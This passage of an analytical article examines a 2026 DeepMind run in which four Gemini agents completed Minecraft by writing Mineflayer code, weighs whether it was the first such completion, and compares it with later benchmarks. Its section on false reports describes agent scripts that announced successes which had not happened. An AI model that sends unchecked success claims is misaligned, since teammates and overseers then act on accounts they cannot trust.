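Suppose the second throw started at (x₂, z₂) and had the direction (u₂, w₂). At the crossing, both lines have the same x and the same z, which gives two equations. Solving them for the distance along the first line gives

t = [u₂ (z₂ + 164.5) − w₂ (x₂ − 17.5)] / (−0.9461 u₂ − 0.3237 w₂).

If the lines are parallel, they never cross and the denominator is zero. janesick's program checked for this before dividing.

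The program put the crossing at (432, −1376). It is easy to check that this point lies on the first line. To get from x = 17.5 to x = 432, the line has to run for

t = (432 − 17.5) / 0.3237 ≈ 1,280.5 blocks.

At that distance, z = −164.5 − 0.9461 × 1,280.5 ≈ −1,376, as reported.

The portal room was actually at (463, −1406), 31 blocks farther east and 30 farther north. The distance between the two points is

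√(31² + 30²) = √1,861 ≈ 43 blocks.

Despite what looks like a small measuring error, janesick's calculation was probably correct to the nearest block. Eyes of Ender lead to the stronghold's first room, a spiral staircase, not to the portal room. Minecraft divides its worlds into 16-by-16-block columns called chunks. According to *Eyes of Ender and "/locate structure stronghold" point to the corner*, an entry in Mojang's bug tracker, the eyes point to the corner of the staircase's chunk instead of to the stairs. The bug affects version 1.20.4, which the agents were playing.

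janesick's crossing is exactly such a corner, since 432 is 27 × 16 and 1,376 is 86 × 16. Only one position in 256 is a chunk corner, so an inaccurate estimate would be unlikely to land on one by luck. The stairs are always four blocks east and four blocks south of the corner, which puts them at (436, −1372). The portal room is never within five rooms of the staircase, according to the Minecraft Wiki. The 43 blocks therefore come from the layout of the stronghold.

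Such accuracy is hard to achieve because the eye flies only about 12 blocks, and janesick had to extend that path to more than a hundred times its length. A measurement error of a tenth of a block at the end of the flight would have made the line miss by about 11 blocks at the stronghold. The program got exact coordinates from Mineflayer and recorded them to four decimal places.

### Twelve eyes on one player

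The team then had to get its eyes of ender to the stronghold, 1.3 kilometres from the village. auratian was carrying all twelve when it drowned. The dropped eyes would vanish after five minutes, and walking 1.3 kilometres takes about that long, so a player who respawned in the village might not have got back in time.

bulicame was only 8 blocks from the place where auratian died. janesick and auratian each sent it the exact location and the minute when the eyes would disappear, and bulicame picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare. At the agents' average pace, that left bulicame time for about one more program.

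Without the rescue, the team would have needed six more blaze rods and up to twelve more pearls. It had already lost one full set of powder when janesick burned, and it had again given one player everything for the portal. Dividing the eyes among the four players would have limited the loss from any one death.

At 13h17 bulicame reported that all twelve eyes were in place and the portal was lit. The first player entered the End 16 minutes later.

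### Why the dragon took nearly 14 hours

The dragon has 200 health points, ten times as many as a player, according to DigMinecraft's *Ender Dragon in Minecraft*. It killed the agents 69 times, or about once every 12 minutes during this last step.

The agents' slow reactions must have made the fight harder. An agent spent an average of about 84 seconds between programs reading, thinking and writing, and its character stood idle during that time unless it had left code running in the background. Standing idle is dangerous on the platform where players arrive in the End, because the dragon can attack them there. The team wrote down a rule never to wait on that platform. The agents also built a bridge from it to the main island and a staircase up the island's cliff.

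Another rule was to approach the dragon only while it was perching, meaning it had landed in the middle of the island. A player with a sword can reach it then, but arrows do not hurt it, according to wiki.ronlab.site's *Ender Dragon*. The agents could tell what the dragon was doing by reading its internal data, including the number of its current behaviour phase. Human players don't see that number and have to watch the dragon instead.

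Sometimes the dragon got stuck. Minecraft can stop simulating parts of a world that have no players nearby and load them again when a player returns, and the agents wanted to use this to reset the dragon. But the game keeps the area around the exit portal loaded while any player is within 192 blocks of a point above the centre of the island, so all four agents had to leave.

The agents could not leave the End alive until the dragon was dead. About seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four jumped into the void within six minutes of one another so that they would respawn at their beds in the Overworld. From there they could return through the portal. Human players use the same shortcut.

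After the reset, the crystals on top of the ten obsidian pillars were still the main obstacle, because they kept healing the dragon to full health between attacks. Expert speedrunners can deal damage faster than the crystals heal it, but the agents paused so long between programs that they had little chance of doing the same.

auratian pointed out the crystals about 21 hours into the run, when the team had been working on the dragon for more than seven hours. Guides for beginners explain what the crystals do, so Argon almost certainly knew this from its training data. The agents had also been able to read the dragon's health as a number. Their difficulty was in connecting what they knew with what was going wrong. The written rules may have made this harder by keeping the team's attention on where to stand and when to attack, but that is only a guess.

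auratian also worked out how to reach the crystals without a pickaxe. A player could stack dirt beside a pillar to climb it, punch the crystal, then dig back down through the dirt by hand. This was especially useful to a player who had just died and lost its tools, because anyone can collect dirt with bare hands.

The dragon could also recover from sword wounds, but a crystal stayed broken even if the player who destroyed it died a moment later. The team destroyed all ten crystals in four hours and forty minutes, an average of 28 minutes each, and gyldenia destroyed six of them.

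The dragon died about 40 minutes after the team destroyed the last crystal. bulicame had 2.5 of its 20 health points left when it struck the final blow. If the team had started on the crystals as soon as it reached the End and worked at the same pace, it would have finished after about 19 hours. But it might have worked more slowly then, because it had not yet learned to survive there.

### Messages and shared code

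The agents exchanged 229 chat messages before the win, about one every seven minutes. An agent saw new messages only in the output of its next program, so chat was a poor way to coordinate quick movements but worked better for warnings, locations and plans. The team also kept notes in shared memory, including the coordinates of chests, portals and dangers.

Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia told the others about a quirk in crafting through Mineflayer and explained a way around it. All four agents later used a helper function containing this fix, which appears in 655 of their programs (24%). The agents thus built some of the reusable code that Voyager's designers had supplied in advance.

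Programs could also leave values and functions in the computer's memory for later programs to use. The agents kept 146 of these, including 42 helper functions. One counted items, one made a character walk for a set time, and another ran in the background to keep a character afloat in water.

The most widely used item that Faldor and colleagues describe solved a problem with time limits. When a program ran out of time, some of its code could keep running and interfere with the next program. For example, the old code might make the character walk toward a tree while the new code was trying to make it fight. The agents dealt with this by using a counter, which appears in 1,519 programs, more than half of the total. A simple version of the idea would look like this:

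```js
global.latest = (global.latest || 0) + 1
const mine = global.latest
while (global.latest === mine) {
  await doNextStep()
}
```

Each program adds 1 to a shared number when it starts and saves the result. It keeps running only while the shared number matches the one it saved. When a newer program starts, the number changes, and the old program stops before its next step.

### Two false reports

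Agents could have a program post messages automatically, which sometimes led to false claims. auratian's program once announced a success that had not happened. Two minutes later auratian corrected it, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch", meaning that the program could announce success without first checking that the task had worked.

janesick made a more serious error when it burned to death with the twelve portions of blaze powder. One second later, a message from janesick told the team that it was coming back with them. The likely cause is again a message written in advance, since one second is too short for an agent to learn of its death and compose a reply. gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

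Both corrections took about one average cycle of play, so the agents noticed the errors quickly. The second case is stronger evidence of teamwork, because gyldenia had to check a teammate's claim against other information. If the others had believed the message, they could have kept waiting for powder that no longer existed.

Argon also checked with a teammate in a test unrelated to Minecraft. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a team must choose between two landing sites for an aircraft. Only the ground liaison knows that one site has flooded, and the liaison does not mention it at first.

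Argon initially favoured the flooded site, but it asked the liaison directly for any private updates before deciding, learned of the flood and switched to the other site. It passed all six runs of the test. The test is a short conversation, far simpler than a day of shared work, but the results suggest that Argon's checking in Minecraft was not a one-off.

### How much the instructions asked for

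Faldor and colleagues describe the team's habits as emergent, meaning that no one specified them, but this is truer of some habits than of others. The agents' general instructions, which are the same for every environment, told them to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, report honestly, and record workarounds in memory so that they would not meet the same obstacle twice.

The agents were therefore following people's instructions when they wrote helper functions and notes on Mineflayer's quirks, but they decided what to build and record, and they did it well. auratian's correction of its own message also follows from the instruction to be honest.

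The instructions had less to do with the roles and rescues. They left the players to decide how to share the work, without proposing roles or mentioning the recovery of a teammate's items. Gyldenia's correction fits the general advice to verify results, but there was no specific instruction to check other players' claims. Argon had also learned from a great deal of human writing, including many descriptions of teamwork, and the agents could have drawn on those without any prompting.

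A run without the general instructions would help separate their effect from the model's own habits. Faldor and colleagues counted teamwork by searching the chat for simple text patterns, and one message could count toward several kinds of behaviour, so their counts cannot separate the two.

### 605 deaths in a lasting world

The players died 605 times before the win, mostly to monsters. That is about 151 deaths each. Four players in a run of 1,634 minutes add up to 6,536 minutes of play, so each player died on average once every

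6,536 / 605 ≈ 10.8 minutes.

The team averaged one death every 2 minutes and 42 seconds, or one for every four or five programs. The dragon caused only 11% of the deaths. The count comes from the server log, so it probably also includes deliberate jumps into the void, which were not failures.

At this rate, the agents would have done badly under rules that made death final. If deaths came at random at the average rate, a player's chance of surviving for 30 minutes would be

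e^(−30/10.8) ≈ 6%.

Scientific American reports that DreamerV3's researchers reset the game every 30 minutes so that the agent would learn general rules and not get used to one world. But an agent that starts again with nothing every half hour is very unlikely to reach the End.

The Gemini agents played in one world for the whole run, so their portals, bridges and chests remained after every death. They also kept their notes, so an agent could use a lesson from one life in the next. When one agent died, the other three could keep working or collect the dropped items. After the team lit the End portal at 13h17, they would not have to make another twelve eyes of ender if an agent died.

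The server restarted six times, which paused the world for about 20 minutes in total. It saved the world every five minutes and returned to the latest save after a failure, so each failure could erase up to five minutes of play, including any deaths.

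## Was it the first completion?

The server log is good evidence that the Gemini team killed the dragon, but DeepMind also claims that no one had done it this way before. In the abstract of their paper, Faldor and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the run was "the first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents". After a comma, they add that the agents did it with only the standard Mineflayer library, on a seed that nobody had scouted, and without other game-specific tools written by people. The sentence contains six conditions:

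| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI agents | An AI system decides what to do |
| Autonomous | Nobody helps during the run |
| End-to-end | The run starts in a new world with no items and ends with the dragon's death |
| No pre-scouted seed | Nobody has explored the map in advance |
| Only the standard Mineflayer library | The agents act through the library as published |
| No other human-written game tools | Nobody gives the agents helper functions, a planner or a skill library made for Minecraft |

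On a broad reading, the claim is that no AI agents had ever completed Minecraft by themselves, and the words after the comma only describe how these agents did it. Any earlier completion by an AI agent would disprove this. On a narrow reading, other agents may have completed the game, but none had met all six conditions. The comma favours the broad reading, but the rest of the paper fits the narrow one better because it cites two earlier dragon kills by AI agents. The paper does not mention an older kill by a program called AltoClef.

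### AltoClef, a scripted bot

AltoClef is a free program that plays Minecraft by itself. According to the project's README, altoclef, it "became the first bot to beat Minecraft fully autonomously" on 24 May 2021. Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry, *altoclef*, lists the code repository's creation date as 15 December 2020, five months earlier, and includes the makers' link to a video of the run.

AltoClef splits a task into smaller tasks until each one is simple enough to carry out. A user can ask for any of more than 400 items, and the bot will gather the materials and make it, starting from a new survival world. Along the way it collects and cooks food, dodges projectiles and fends off monsters. It can also beat the game without user input. This description is based on a README for Minecraft 1.18. Mojang released that version six months after the first kill, so the bot of May 2021 may have had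 fewer of these abilities.

Braam explains that AltoClef's programmers gave it a detailed list of subgoals to complete in order, so it doesn't work out for itself how to reach the dragon. Because the list included some steps that a player can skip, he expected the bot would never beat the speedrunning record.

Another program, Baritone, handles AltoClef's movement. It finds routes with A*, which gives each position n that the player could reach a score:

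f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the time it takes to get from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the time from n to the destination. The search always continues from the position with the lowest score, so it spends little time on routes that lead away from the goal. If h never overestimates the remaining time, the route A* settles on is the fastest one available.

Baritone's developers simplified the search by allowing only eight walking directions, 45 degrees apart. Minecraft processes a player's input every 50 milliseconds, so a jump can begin up to 50 milliseconds after the command. To cross a gap safely, the program must therefore calculate a whole area from which the jump will succeed, and doing this for every possible angle would take too long.

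The restriction costs the most when the destination lies halfway between two of the eight directions. On flat, open ground, the player then walks

1 / cos 22.5° ≈ 1.08

times the straight-line distance, or about 8% too far. Braam wrote a pathfinder that allows more angles, and it found a faster route than Baritone in 85% of his tests. An 8% detour matters to someone who wants a world record, but it doesn't stop a bot from killing the dragon.

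According to Braam, AltoClef completed the game in less than three hours. The Gemini team took more than nine times as long. Braam doesn't say whether AltoClef's run was the one from May 2021, and neither his description nor the README gives the seed or the difficulty. The evidence for AltoClef's kill is therefore its makers' own account and video, with nothing like DeepMind's complete set of logs.

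Braam's main reservation is that AltoClef could see through obstacles, because it read game data that players aren't supposed to have. But the Gemini agents had the same advantage, since Mineflayer also reports blocks behind solid rock. Anyone who disqualifies AltoClef for this reason has to disqualify the Gemini team too.

### What "AI agent" excludes

The page that reports AltoClef's three-hour completion also includes Braam's remark that Minecraft "has yet to be won by a computer". The remark follows a list of games, including chess and Go, in which programs had beaten the best human players. To win Minecraft in that sense, a program would have to finish faster than the best speedrunners, whose record was then just under ten minutes. AltoClef completed the game but didn't come close to that record, and neither did the Gemini team, which took 27 hours.

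Braam's remark therefore gives no reason to discount AltoClef's kill. The word "autonomous" doesn't exclude it either, because AltoClef's makers and DeepMind both use the word to mean that nobody intervened during the run. If AltoClef doesn't count, it must be because it isn't an AI agent. Faldor and colleagues don't discuss scripted bots, so they never explain how they distinguish them from AI agents.

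AltoClef is an AI agent in an older, broader sense of the term, because it chooses its actions based on what it observes in the game. AI researchers invented A* in the 1960s while working on a robot called Shakey. Most histories of AI include Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 using search and chess knowledge that people had put into it.

AltoClef also does more than replay recorded moves. Trees, lava and fortresses are in different places in every world, so the program has to find them and adjust its route.

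Researchers now usually reserve the term "AI agent" for systems that learn or run on a trained model. All the Minecraft agents that Faldor and colleagues review are of this kind. Braam made a similar distinction in 2022, calling AltoClef a program or a bot and using "AI agent" for systems such as the entries in the MineRL competition.

A better reason for the distinction than changing usage is who worked out how to beat the game. AltoClef's programmers did so before the run began, and their program carried out the plan. The Gemini agents also played through scripts, but they wrote the scripts themselves, using what Argon already knew about Minecraft. No one had turned that knowledge into a procedure for them.

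DeepMind can reasonably leave AltoClef out as long as readers understand that "AI agents" excludes scripted bots. AltoClef had finished Minecraft by itself more than five years earlier, so the claim would be false if it covered all computer programs.

### Two kills in the weeks before the paper

The two kills that Faldor and colleagues cite are harder to exclude because language models or other AI models made the decisions. Both came from what the paper calls community projects, meaning no large laboratory was behind them.

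Mine AI MCP, by a developer or group called AI Bengineering, killed the dragon on 15 September 2026, a month before DeepMind's paper came out. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, controlled the single player by calling 37 high-level tools. The game was set to Normal difficulty. MCP normally stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software.

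A tool here is a ready-made function. The model chooses one and fills in details, such as which block to mine, and existing code carries out the action. The Gemini agents had to write that code themselves. How much the tools helped Claude depends on what they did, which DeepMind doesn't describe. A tool for mining a named block would have helped about as much as one of Voyager's helper functions, while one that kept hunting blazes until the player had enough rods would also have supplied part of the strategy.

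The other project, by R. Malde, combined a planner with a second model that chose actions. It played on Peaceful difficulty with a fixed speedrunning seed. The only date in DeepMind's reference is 20 September 2026, when Malde created the repository. Faldor and colleagues consulted the repository on 13 October, so Malde had reported the kill by then.

This account of both projects comes from one sentence in DeepMind's paper, and DeepMind had an interest in stressing how its own run differed. AI Bengineering has published its code and a dataset, so others have material for checking the kill.

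The broad reading is hard to defend even on DeepMind's account. Faldor and colleagues describe both kills as "end-to-end" and call Claude Opus 5 an agent. Only the word "autonomous" could still exclude Mine AI MCP, and they never suggest that a person helped Claude during the run. They write instead that their setting "differs mainly in what the agents were given".

The phrase "to our knowledge" doesn't make the broad reading defensible, because the researchers knew about both projects before they published. They write that the projects "reported" kills, without confirming them. But if they had doubted a report that contradicted their abstract, they would have had good reason to say so.

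DeepMind could still have been first if its run took place before 15 September. The paper gives no calendar date for the run, but the company presumably had Argon for some time before announcing it on 30 September. Faldor and colleagues distinguish their run by its conditions, as the narrow reading does, and do not argue that it took place earlier.

### How speedrunners separate such runs

Speedrunners have long had to decide which completions they can fairly compare. Their rulebook, *Minecraft: Java Edition Speedrunning Rules*, has separate categories for random seeds, set seeds, Peaceful difficulty and teams. These categories help show which of DeepMind's conditions matter.

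Speedrunners finish Minecraft much faster when they can prepare for a particular seed. PCGamesN's *A glimpse into the unpredictable world of Minecraft speedrunning* (2019) describes how random-seed players land in unfamiliar worlds and have to improvise to get their ender pearls and blaze rods. The record is 6 minutes and 39 seconds for a random seed and 1 minute and 29 seconds for a set seed, which is about four and a half times as fast.

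Peaceful difficulty changes the game even more. Blazes don't appear on it, so Malde's seed probably had an already full End portal, which would have let the agent skip the Nether and the hunt for pearls. If its instructions included the portal's location, it could also skip the search for the stronghold. The Gemini team took nine hours to get from its Nether portal to its first Eyes of Ender. Malde's agent still had to kill the dragon, but its task was probably much shorter.

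The speedrunning rulebook puts Easy, Normal and Hard runs in the same categories, so by speedrunners' standards, Claude playing on Normal and the Gemini team on Easy is a minor difference. Team size is a major difference, because the rulebook has separate co-op categories for two, three, four, five to nine, and ten or more players.

Which completion counts as the first depends partly on the conditions chosen for the claim. DeepMind did not include difficulty or team size in its claim, and Mine AI MCP had the harder conditions in both respects. If the claim had specified a single player, or Normal difficulty or higher, Mine AI MCP would have qualified and the Gemini team would not. DeepMind discloses its team size and difficulty setting elsewhere in the paper.

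None of these AI runs could appear on the speedrunners' leaderboards. The rules allow each key to trigger only one game input and ban macros during a run, with a few exceptions such as resizing the window. A program that walks to a distant fortress on a single command breaks these rules.

### Is pathfinding a human-written game tool?

In the abstract of its paper, DeepMind mentions only the standard Mineflayer library. In the body, it says the agents also had the separate pathfinder plugin, so the abstract's description is accurate only if "the standard Mineflayer library" includes that plugin.

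One argument against counting it that way is that pathfinder, which people wrote specifically for Minecraft, does for the Gemini agents what Baritone does for AltoClef. Like Baritone, it searches with A*, and it has built-in information about the game, such as which blocks a player can stand on and how long each takes to dig through. It handles a hard part of the game for the agent, which can cross more than a kilometre of rough terrain with one command.

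Pathfinder supplies movement but no strategy. Faldor and colleagues write that Mineflayer "does not know how to play". Pathfinder can take a player to a Nether fortress, but the agent has to work out that it needs to go there.

Baritone's history supports this reply. According to Braam, 54 people had worked on it over the four years to 2022, so it was about three years old when AltoClef first killed the dragon. Good pathfinding had been available all that time, but someone still had to write the plan and the code for fighting, crafting and gathering, which the agents did in the Gemini run.

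Pathfinder is still a game tool that people wrote, as the word "other" in DeepMind's claim allows.

Which kinds of help to allow depends on what one wants to test. *Minecraft: Java Edition Speedrunning Rules* allows NinjabrainBot, a program that calculates where the stronghold is from the player's measurements of thrown eyes, but bans software that moves the player. The agent janesick had to program the same calculation itself. Speedrunners want to test how well a person plays, so they allow help with arithmetic but not with the controls. DeepMind did the opposite because it wanted to test planning and programming.

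Mineflayer and Mine AI MCP's 37 tools both let a model act without pressing keys. They differ only in how much they automate, and "high-level" suggests that Claude's tools automated more in each step. DeepMind's stronger argument is that it added no game tools of its own.

### Which reading survives

The table compares the four candidates on the six conditions and on the two that the claim leaves out. "Not stated" means that the information is in neither the makers' README nor the accounts by Braam and DeepMind.

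| | AltoClef | Mine AI MCP | Malde's agent | Gemini team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the kill | 24 May 2021 | 15 September 2026 | By 13 October 2026 | By 15 October 2026 |
| AI agents | Only in the broad sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, according to its makers | Not stated, but DeepMind reports no human help | Not stated, but DeepMind reports no human help | Yes |
| End-to-end | Yes | Yes | Yes, but probably by a shorter route | Yes |
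| No pre-scouted seed | Not stated | Not stated | No | Yes |
| Only the standard Mineflayer library | No | No | Not stated | Yes, if pathfinder counts as part of it |
| No other human-written game tools | No, people wrote the whole strategy | No, it had 37 high-level tools | Not stated | Yes |
| Difficulty | Not stated | Normal | Peaceful | Easy |
| Players | One | One | Not stated | Four |

Gemini 4 Argon's kill was not the first in the broad sense, because DeepMind's account says a Claude agent had killed the dragon a month before the paper came out. Gemini's kill would count as the first only if someone had helped Claude during its run, or if the Gemini run took place earlier than its publication date suggests, and there is no evidence for either.

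DeepMind's claim to the first completion holds up under the narrow reading, because the Gemini team is the only one of the four candidates known to meet all six conditions. The claim depends mostly on the conditions on tools, which exclude both AltoClef and Mine AI MCP. The seed condition definitely excludes only Malde's agent.

Most of DeepMind's conditions limit how much of the work people could do for the agents. This makes the list better than an arbitrary one, though almost any run can be the first of its kind with enough conditions. A more exact claim would be that this was the first known dragon kill by AI agents that wrote all their own game programs, using only Mineflayer and its pathfinder.

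Two small projects reported dragon kills within about a month of each other, which suggests that by September 2026 language models had become good enough for hobbyists to attempt the whole game. Someone else may have succeeded without publishing it, or published it where DeepMind did not look, so any claim to be first can cover only known completions.

### How the press reported the claim

Several news reports described the achievement without its conditions. *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* (Dent, 2026) mentions the agents' autonomy in its headline but not Mineflayer, the random seed or the difficulty. The Spanish headline *Gemini 4 logra lo imposible y termina 'Minecraft' sin ayuda humana* (Miranda, 2026) goes further, saying that Gemini 4 "achieves the impossible", although scripted software had been finishing the game since 2021 and Claude had done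 it the month before.

Leong (2026), in *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours*, reports that the agents won without "game-specific modifications" and contrasts them with systems that rely on scripts. DeepMind left the game unmodified, but the agents played entirely through their own scripts and a library made for Minecraft. Leong mentions an open-source interface library without explaining what it does. He also credits "multimodal reasoning", which usually means reasoning about pictures as well as text, although the agents played from text alone.

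The subheading of *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) quotes DeepMind's claim but puts a full stop after "AI agents", where the paper has a comma. Someone who reads only the subheading would get the broad reading of the claim. The article itself quotes the whole sentence and explains that the agents wrote code for Mineflayer rather than controlling their characters directly. It doesn't mention the two earlier kills that the paper cites.

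Tom's Hardware was more careful in *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. The full headline attributes the result to DeepMind, mentions the 2,783 programs, the 605 deaths and the Easy difficulty, and does not call the run a first.

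## What one run through code shows

People care about the first dragon kill mainly for what it suggests about AI agents in general. Inferring a general ability from this run means assuming that the agents faced roughly the same game as a human player, that their success carries over to tasks they know less about, and that they can repeat it. Faldor and colleagues give reasons to doubt each assumption, and two other studies from the same autumn measured some of what a single run cannot show.

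### What the agents could see

A Minecraft server sends each player's computer all the blocks in the surrounding area, including those inside solid rock. The ordinary game draws only the surfaces in view, but Mineflayer gives a program all the data. DeepMind's example of a typical program mines "every iron ore within 16 blocks". A sphere of that radius holds about 17,000 blocks. A person digging a tunnel one block wide and two high uncovers eight blocks per metre, so they would have to dig about two kilometres to check as many. The program's advantage is large even though players also find a lot of ore in open caves. Many multiplayer servers ban modifications that let people see through rock.

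Buried ore probably mattered little in this run, because the team had diamonds within two hours and spent most of the 27 hours on blaze powder and the dragon.

Information about creatures probably helped more. A program can get the exact position of every creature nearby, even one behind a wall.

A person can recognise most of the dragon's behaviour phases by watching it fly, and every player in the fight sees its health as a bar on the screen. Receiving this internal state as data mainly spared the agents from interpreting a picture, and they still fought for more than seven hours before they targeted the healing crystals.

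The pathfinder plugin also saved the Gemini agents a lot of work, because people plan their routes by eye. The agents always had the plugin, so their run doesn't show how they would have done without it. A benchmark from November 2026 gives a better idea of how much such help matters.

### LiveCraft: the same route from the screen

*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on the route to the dragon. In the main setting, the agent gets a screenshot, then holds keys, moves the mouse or clicks for up to 20 seconds before it gets another screenshot. The game keeps running while the model thinks. A separate program reads the game's data, which the agent cannot see, and records which checkpoints the agent has passed.

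The researchers divided the route into eight stages. Each starts in a prepared world with the equipment it requires, so an agent that can't find iron still gets a chance at the dragon. Agents had two hours per stage. The scores are percentages of each stage's checkpoints:

| Stage | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and shelter | 64.3 | 50.0 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
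| Stone tools and food | 76.9 | 76.9 | 30.8 | 23.1 |
| Iron tools | 13.3 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond mining | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Nether resources | 18.2 | 18.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stronghold search | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| End portal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dragon fight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 30.3 | 27.7 | 12.8 | 11.5 |

No system completed a stage. The scores of 50 for the stronghold search overstate the agents' progress, because the agents earned them by making and throwing Eyes of Ender, which they could do without moving. None reached the stronghold. GLM-5.3-flash worked out the right direction but got lost among the trees after dark, died 11 times and got no closer than 800 blocks.

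LiveCraft also includes a continuous game, in which an agent starts with nothing and has ten hours to kill the dragon. Xie and colleagues ran it with three interfaces. Besides the screen, they tried "Basic" tools, which describe the visible surroundings in text and carry out single actions such as mining a block within reach. "Macro" tools also reveal buried ore, find long routes, collect materials in bulk and include routines for fighting the dragon. The researchers ran each interface in real time and with the game paused while the model was thinking:

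| Interface | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, real time | 32.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 1.3 |
| Screen, paused | 40.8 | 19.7 | 17.1 | 15.8 |
| Basic tools, real time | 48.7 | 43.4 | 39.5 | 7.9 |
| Basic tools, paused | 59.2 | 44.7 | 39.5 | 43.4 |
| Macro tools, real time | 89.5 | 77.6 | 65.8 | 78.9 |
| Macro tools, paused | 96.1 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 84.2 |

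Only one of these 24 runs, by Claude Opus 5.5 with Macro tools and a paused game, killed the dragon. That run missed three of the 76 checkpoints, so Xie and colleagues do not count the game as solved.

They adapted the Macro tools from Mine AI MCP, the project behind Claude Opus 5's dragon kill in September. The adapted tools have commands for locating the stronghold, destroying a crystal and attacking the dragon when it perches. If the original tools were similar, people had already written much of what the Gemini agents had to work out and program for themselves.

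Mineflayer with pathfinder falls between the Basic and Macro tools. Like the Macro tools, it reveals buried blocks and digs or bridges its way across long distances, but it has no dragon routines. The Gemini agents could also write code that kept running while they thought, whereas a player controlled through Basic tools stands still between commands.

Unlike the Gemini team, none of the LiveCraft systems killed the dragon in real time, but each had only one player and ten hours. After ten hours, the Gemini team had not yet made its first Eye of Ender.

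### What held the screen agents back

Slow thinking alone doesn't explain why the agents completed no stage from the screen. When the game kept running, 14 to 44 seconds of game time passed between an agent's actions, long enough for a zombie to kill a player who is standing still. Pausing the game while the agents thought cut deaths from 10.5 to 5.7 per hour of game time, but they still completed no stage. The paused agents averaged only 3 to 19 minutes of game time in their two hours, compared with 23 to 107 without pausing. They made at least as many decisions, though, so a lack of turns doesn't explain the result either.

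Xie and colleagues then changed what the agents received and how they acted, with the game paused throughout. These are the average scores over the eight stages:

| Agent receives | Agent acts with | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Keyboard and mouse | 38.4 | 21.0 | 21.4 | 15.8 |
| Screenshots and player data | Keyboard and mouse | 55.8 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 22.7 |
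| Text | Keyboard and mouse | 38.6 | 42.2 | 45.1 | 27.7 |
| Screenshots | Basic tools | 32.6 | 29.8 | 24.4 | 16.0 |
| Text | Basic tools | 81.0 | 70.5 | 45.2 | 75.7 |

Claude gained almost nothing from text alone and lost a little with tools alone, but the two together more than doubled its score and raised GPT-6 Astra's nearly fivefold. A command to mine a block is not much use to an agent that can't tell where the block is, and good information is hard to use with clumsy controls. The Gemini agents had both text and commands.

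Screenshots can still provide information that text lacks. Claude did much better with screenshots and a short readout of its position, health and inventory than with text alone, at least when it used the keyboard and mouse. Each figure comes from one run per stage, so small differences mean little, but for three of the systems the jump in the last row is too large to dismiss.

The agents also lost track of where they had been. On average, they earned 13.1 of their final 20.6 points in the first quarter of a real-time screen run and 3.5 in the second half. Xie and colleagues used an AI agent to label the main cause of each failure. In the 224 screen runs, real-time and paused combined, it chose getting lost most often, for 65 runs. The Gemini agents avoided much of this problem by using Pathfinder.

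GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, scored low because it ended runs early. In all 16 of its screen runs on the stages, it stopped early and reported that it had not reached the goal. In the continuous game with Basic tools and no pauses, it quit after 31 minutes and scored 7.9. With pauses, it used the full ten hours and scored 43.4, about the same as DeepSeek's model.

Even an agent that keeps going may stop making progress. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour Minecraft test, but farmed potatoes for several hours after a creeper blew it up. The Gemini team's persistence was therefore an achievement. The team kept working toward the dragon for 27 hours, through hundreds of deaths, without a person telling it to carry on.

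### Better memory, half an hour of play

If agents fail because they forget, better memory should take them further. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* tests this on a dragon task with 24 milestones. Its system, MFM, saves every picture and action to files and keeps an index that the agent can search by time, place or event. The agent also writes its own notes, plans and small programs. An agent that has forgotten where its mine is can look up an old picture of the entrance and compare it with the current view.

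The researchers ran each version in three different worlds. With GPT-6 Astra as the model, the average number of milestones was as follows:

| Memory | Milestones out of 24 |
|---|---|
| None that lasts | 6.3 |
| PRO-LONG, a searchable text log | 11.0 |
| VISTA, an archive of pictures | 12.7 |
| MFM | 16.0 |
| MFM without stored pictures | 9.7 |
| MFM with a plain log in place of the index | 9.3 |

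MFM's sixteenth milestone is normally picking up netherrack, the Nether's common rock, and the next is killing a blaze. The agents reached the Nether but didn't get much further, and none of them killed the dragon, whichever model or memory they used.

The time limit made a kill very unlikely. Each run lasted 36,000 steps, which is half an hour of game time at 20 steps a second. Even an expert may need most of that half hour to find a diamond. Some runs took up to 14 hours of real time because of the agents' thinking. An agent that died also lost its items and everything it had built, keeping only its memory. The Gemini team had about 54 times as much game time and a world that stayed as the agents left it.

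These agents, too, had more to work with than the screen. They received their position, health and inventory as text, and could use ready-made movements such as walking to a given point. So the study is better evidence about memory than about vision. In a separate test, fresh agents had to find iron, diamond or gold in a world that an earlier agent had explored. They succeeded in 1 of 12 attempts with no inherited memory and in 11 of 12 with all of the explorer's memory.

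The Gemini agents also depended on saved notes. DeepMind's software shortened an agent's context whenever it grew too long, and agents had instructions to save anything they would need afterwards.

### Easy difficulty and prior knowledge

Easy difficulty weakened the monsters. A blow from the dragon's head takes 10 of an unarmoured player's 20 health points on Normal but 6 on Easy, so a player at full health survives three blows instead of one. Difficulty doesn't affect lava, drowning or falls into the void, which caused some of the deaths that set the team back most. The team would probably have died more often on Normal and taken longer. But Claude killed the dragon on Normal in September, so an AI agent doesn't need Easy difficulty to finish the game.

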